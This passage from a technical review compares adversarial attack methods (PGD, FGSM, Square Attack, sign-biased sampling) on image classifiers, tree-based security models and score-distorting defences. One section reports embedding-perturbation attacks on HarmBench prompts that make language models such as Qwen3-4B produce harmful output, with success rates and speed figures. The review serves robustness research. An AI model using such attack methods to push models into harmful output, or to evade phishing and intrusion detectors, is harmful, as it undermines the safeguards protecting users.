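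An attacker may also do better by estimating reliability for regions rather than single components. In *SeRI*, Wang et al. (2026) repeatedly divide an image into smaller regions to find the sensitive ones, and report that this improves existing label-only attacks on two datasets. Using regions leaves fewer signs to estimate. If an ImageNet image has 256 regions in each of three colour channels, an attacker using 500 probes that move whole regions would find the right sign for a typical region 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a typical single component.

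## Which approach is most efficient under an l-infinity limit?

If the attacker can compute useful gradients, PGD with an adaptive step size is the most efficient well-tested attack. Square Attack is the better choice if the attacker sees only scores or the gradients are misleading. Sign-biased sampling can't be ranked yet, because nobody appears to have published a test of it against PGD and Square Attack using the same amount of computation. The closest direct evidence is Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's noisy FGSM experiment, which used the same kind of random draw, but only once per image and without comparing it to another attack. The comparisons below apply to sign-biased sampling only by analogy.

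Many comparisons between attacks are uneven. Cinà and colleagues complain that each new attack is shown to beat its predecessors in tests that use different settings and a different number of forward and backward passes. Their benchmark gives every attack the same maximum number of passes, but it covers only gradient-based attacks.

### What 100 forward passes can buy

A fair comparison uses the same models, images and ε for every attack and counts all forward and backward passes. If a backward pass again counts as two forward passes, the sampler needs N + 3 forward passes for N draws. PGD needs 3k + 1 for k steps, including a check of the final point, and Square Attack needs one per query. A budget of 100 forward passes therefore allows 97 biased draws, 33 PGD steps or 100 Square Attack queries.

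The amount of compute assumed for a backward pass mainly affects PGD. If a backward pass takes as much compute as one forward pass, PGD gets 49 steps and the sampler gets 98 draws. If it takes as much as three forward passes, PGD gets 24 steps and the sampler gets 96 draws.

The table shows the results of the earlier linear calculation for a CIFAR-10 image whose gradient components follow a bell curve. It uses a search that flips one sign at a time in place of Square Attack, whose patches are harder to model.

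| Attack | Forward passes used | Rise in loss, as a share of FGSM's |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4 | 100% |
| PGD, 33 steps | 100 | 100% |
| Best of 97 biased draws, β = 0.8 | 100 | 83% |
| Best of 97 biased draws, β = 0.2 | 100 | 26% |
| SignHunter | 100 | 13% |
| Best of 100 uniform draws | 100 | 6% |
| Single-flip search | 100 | 3% |

Computing the gradient is the most efficient approach, and on a linear loss no further computation improves the result. The ranking of the other methods depends on the query budget. Single-flip search overtakes uniform draws after about 200 queries and overtakes the sign-biased sampler at β = 0.2 after about 1,000.

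Real losses are not linear, so using the 96 forward passes left over after FGSM can improve the attack. But on the robust WideResNet that Benchaira and Cherif attacked, 100 steps of PGD raised the error rate by only about four percentage points over FGSM. A sampler with 97 draws would have roughly that much room to improve on FGSM.

### Success rate or successes per second

Efficiency can also mean the number of successful attacks per second over many inputs, which favours attacks that take little compute, even if they usually fail. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities on language models in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*. They took prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks that make models produce harmful output, and perturbed the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input text. They also trained a linear formula to predict the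 gradient from the model's internal state, so the attack needs no backward pass. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Attack | Success rate | Attempts per second | Successes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.6% | 5.1 | 0.65 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 16.5% | 2.6 | 0.42 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 32.4% | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 35.6% | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| FGSM with predicted gradient | 6.8% | 60.5 | 4.1 |

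Ten-step PGD succeeded almost three times as often as FGSM but produced less than a third as many successes per second. FGSM is not always more efficient, however. On Llama-2-7B, two-step PGD had a success rate of 39.3%, compared with 18.6% for FGSM, and the two produced about the same number of successes per second.

Someone who needs many adversarial examples for training may therefore prefer the attack that takes less compute, while someone who measures a model's robustness needs the high success rate. The predicted gradient is fast partly because the method stops the forward pass at an intermediate layer, so its speed does not imply that a backward pass takes as long as 11 forward passes.

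Taking more steps with the predicted gradient lowered its success rate from 6.8% with one step to 3.9% with ten. A partly wrong direction seems to be worth following once but not repeatedly, which gives some support to using a single gradient as a loose guide. An attacker could also take the sampler's signs from the predicted gradient, but Ciosek and colleagues did not try random draws around it.

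### When Square Attack beat gradient attacks

In 2020, Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that Square Attack could match or beat attacks with full access to the model. Their first test used two adversarially trained MNIST models that other researchers had attacked for years without a limit on computation. At ε = 0.3, Square Attack lowered the accuracy of one to 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the best gradient attack. It lowered the accuracy of the other to 88.25%, slightly above the record low of 88.13%.

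These results are evidence of strength, not efficiency. Square Attack ran 50 times per image with up to 20,000 queries per run, so an image on which every run failed took a million forward passes. The same compute could produce more than 300,000 gradients.

The second test is better evidence of efficiency. It used models trained with clean logit pairing, which pushes the scores for different images closer together, and logit squeezing, which penalises large scores. Both methods mask gradients. Square Attack ran once, with at most 20,000 queries. The table shows the models' accuracy under each attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

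| Model | PGD, one run | PGD, many runs | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit pairing (ε = 0.3) | 62.4% | 4.1% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing (ε = 0.3) | 70.6% | 5.0% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, logit pairing (ε = 16/255) | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing (ε = 16/255) | 27.0% | 1.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

"Many runs" means 10,000 random starting points for MNIST. Even at ten steps per run, that would take as much computation as 300,000 forward passes, 15 times Square Attack's limit of 20,000 queries. Square Attack was clearly more efficient on those two models. For CIFAR-10, PGD had 100 starting points and did better on both models. It would also have used less computation than 20,000 queries if each run had 66 steps or fewer.

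On the MNIST models, SignHunter did barely better than a single run of PGD, perhaps because the gradient's signs are a poor guide there. The sampler relies on the signs at a single point, so it would probably do poorly there too. Running PGD many times succeeds because the runs compute gradients in other parts of the ball.

### Current defences on ImageNet

Square Attack loses its advantage on models whose training makes them more robust without masking their gradients. *RobustBlack* tested it on 5,000 ImageNet images at ε = 4/255, with a limit of 1,000 queries. It succeeded on 79% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50 and 16% against an adversarially trained one. One passage in the paper gives the 79% for a looser limit of 16/255, but 4/255 is more plausible. If the model's clean accuracy is about 76%, Oe and colleagues' figure for Square Attack at 4/255 works out at about 80% after excluding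 images the model misclassifies without an attack.

The table compares success rates on four defended models. The transfer column shows the best of ten attacks that used the gradients of an ordinary surrogate and made no queries during the search.

| Target | AutoAttack | Square Attack | Sign Flip Attack | Best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
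| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

Square Attack had between 32% and 41% as many successes as AutoAttack. AutoAttack has the advantage of using the model's gradients and normally ends with a longer Square Attack, but the comparison still indicates how much an attacker loses without gradients on these models. Sign Flip Attack had only 1,000 queries, compared with 20,000 in its original ImageNet tests, so its low scores are partly due to the smaller query budget.

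Transfer attacks on a robust target became much stronger when the surrogates were also robust. BASES, an attack that combines several surrogates and adjusts the weight given to each using the target's outputs, succeeded on 1.3% of images against Swin-L with ordinary surrogates and 12.6% with robust ones, compared with 8.7% for Square Attack. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, robust surrogates lowered BASES's success rate from 81% to 18%. This suggests that a sampler that takes its signs from a surrogate should use one whose training resembles the target's. The robust surrogates in this test included Swin-B, a smaller model from the same family as Swin-L with the same type of defence, so the gain against Swin-L may be larger than an attacker could usually expect.

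BASES also shows that an attack can make few queries and still need a lot of computation. At its default settings, it queries the target only about 20 times, but each query involves ten PGD steps on ten surrogates, for a total of about 2,000 surrogate gradients. *RobustBlack* counts these as 2,000 model calls, but they are equivalent to 6,000 forward passes, six times Square Attack's limit. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that query counts also leave out the work of training the surrogates, which is especially demanding for ImageNet.

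### Models that have no useful gradient

Many security systems use ensembles of decision trees, whose output changes in jumps. Between jumps the true gradient is zero, so the sampler has no gradient signs to copy. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested such models on phishing and network traffic data. They rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and allowed each to change by up to 0.3.

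ZOO, one of their attacks, estimates each slope by changing one feature slightly and querying the model. They compared it with Square Attack and the label-only HopSkipJump. The table gives results for XGBoost, a widely used tree ensemble. The scores are the model's accuracy averaged over limits from 0 to 0.3, so lower scores again mean a stronger attack.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
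|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

An evaluator who used only ZOO would conclude that XGBoost was almost perfectly robust. ZOO had a larger query budget than Square Attack. On the phishing data, it made 980 queries at each limit, while Square Attack made 150. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps did not improve its result on that dataset. Over five repetitions, the average gap between ZOO and Square Attack was above 0.5 on each dataset.

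ZOO's main problem on trees is probably the small size of its changes, rather than the idea of estimating signs. Tiny changes rarely cross a jump in a tree's output. Full-size changes often do, so SignHunter's full-size flips should work better than ZOO on trees, although Rajhans and Khawarev did not test them.

A gradient also has much less advantage over random search on the phishing data, which has only 48 features, than on images with thousands of components. In the linear calculation, the best of 150 uniform draws achieves nearly half of FGSM's rise, and 150 single flips achieve 96%.

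In the same study, FGSM beat ten-step PGD on a small neural network trained on the UNSW-NB15 data. Average accuracy was 0.713 under FGSM and 0.761 under PGD with a step size of 0.01. Raising the step size to 0.05 lowered accuracy under PGD to 0.679. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute PGD's weaker result to clipping at small limits, but the small step size is a better explanation, because ten steps of 0.01 move a feature by at most 0.10, a third of the largest limit. Any test against this badly tuned version of PGD would have made the sampler look better than it is.

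### Defences that distort the scores

A score-based attack can also fail if the model's owner alters the scores. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* describes a defence that changes the returned probabilities without changing the most likely class. For each query, it computes the gradient of the model's scores with respect to the input, then picks probabilities whose apparent gradient points away from the true one. Averaging repeated queries does not remove the distortion, because the same input always gets the same answer.

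The researchers attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at ε = 0.05 with up to 1,000 queries per image. The average query counts cover only successful attacks. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the total number of queries divided by the number of successes, counting each failure as 1,000 queries.

| Attack | Defence | Success rate | Average queries | Total queries per success |
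|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 99.4% | 112 | 119 |
| | Gradient confusion | 30.7% | 11 | 2,267 |
| SignHunter | None | 99.0% | 230 | 240 |
| | Gradient confusion | 14.5% | 72 | 5,954 |
| Bandits | None | 98.0% | 186 | 206 |
| | Gradient confusion | 28.1% | 99 | 2,656 |

The defence makes Square Attack use 19 times as many queries per success, including queries spent on failed attacks. The reported average is ten times lower with the defence because it counts only successful attacks, which are mostly on easy images where the initial stripes or the first few patches are enough.

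During Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle between the apparent and true gradients was about 25 to 28 degrees, so the defence did not reverse the slope. For small random steps, the researchers' theorem implies that at an angle of 27 degrees, the search wrongly accepts or rejects at least 15% of them. That should slow a search but not stop it, so the distortion probably disrupts Square Attack's large steps more than the local angle suggests.

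They also tested an ImageNet vision transformer with two attacks designed to get around such defences. The stronger one succeeded on 30.1% of images, which they treat as the worst case. Ordinary Square Attack had already succeeded on 33.8%, which is a better estimate of the worst case, so neither attack found a real weakness. Both attacks target other kinds of defence, which rely on randomness or on scores that rise and fall in a pattern.

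The sampler could avoid this defence because it only needs to know whether each draw is misclassified, and the defence never changes the predicted label. If the attacker has the original model's gradient or a good surrogate, the sampler succeeds exactly as often as it would without the defence, though it ranks failed candidates less accurately. Sign Flip Attack and other label-only attacks have the same advantage. The defence also distorts the probabilities that ordinary users receive. On ImageNet, the absolute changes added up to 0.58 on average, more than the intended limit of 0.5.

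### The missing experiment

A direct test would run the sampler, PGD, APGD and Square Attack on the same images. CIFAR-10 is a practical choice, with three models: an ordinary one, one trained on PGD examples, and one trained on single-step attacks so that its gradients are misleading. The two defended models can use the usual limit of 8/255. The ordinary model needs a smaller limit, such as 1/255 or 2/255, because nearly every attack succeeds at 8/255 and the test could not distinguish between them.

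The bias parameter β should run from 0 to 1, with extra values near 1, for example 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.97, 0.99 and 1. Even at β = 0.99, a CIFAR-10 draw has about 15 wrong signs. The table shows equal budgets, counting one gradient as three forward passes.

| Forward passes | Biased draws | PGD | APGD | Square Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10 | 1 run of 4 steps | 1 run of 4 steps | 13 |
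| 100 | 97 | 1 run of 33 steps, or 3 of 10 | 1 run of 33 steps | 100 |
| 1,000 | 997 | 10 runs of 33 steps | 3 runs of 100 steps | 1,000 |

Because the draws are independent, one series of 997 draws also gives the results for budgets of 10 and 97. Square Attack needs a separate run for each budget because its schedule for shrinking the patches depends on the query limit.

Two controls would help explain a good result for the sampler. One is FGSM with several smaller step sizes, each requiring one extra forward pass. If this does equally well, the sampler's advantage comes from FGSM overshooting, and the random signs add nothing. The other is a sampler that follows or reverses the gradient's signs in 4 × 4 patches. Much of Square Attack's speed comes from using patches, so a sampler with independent signs might do worse for that reason alone.

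The experimenter should choose β on images not used in the comparison, because picking the best of ten values after seeing the results would give the sampler an unfair advantage. The experimenter should also count each failed attack as using the full budget, and list separately the images on which FGSM failed.

The differences may be small. With 1,000 images and a success rate of 35%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, too large to place the sampler reliably within a four-point gap between FGSM and PGD. Using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images reduces the standard error to 0.5 points. Testing the ten values of β on the three models would then take at most 300 million forward passes, a modest amount of computation for networks of this size.
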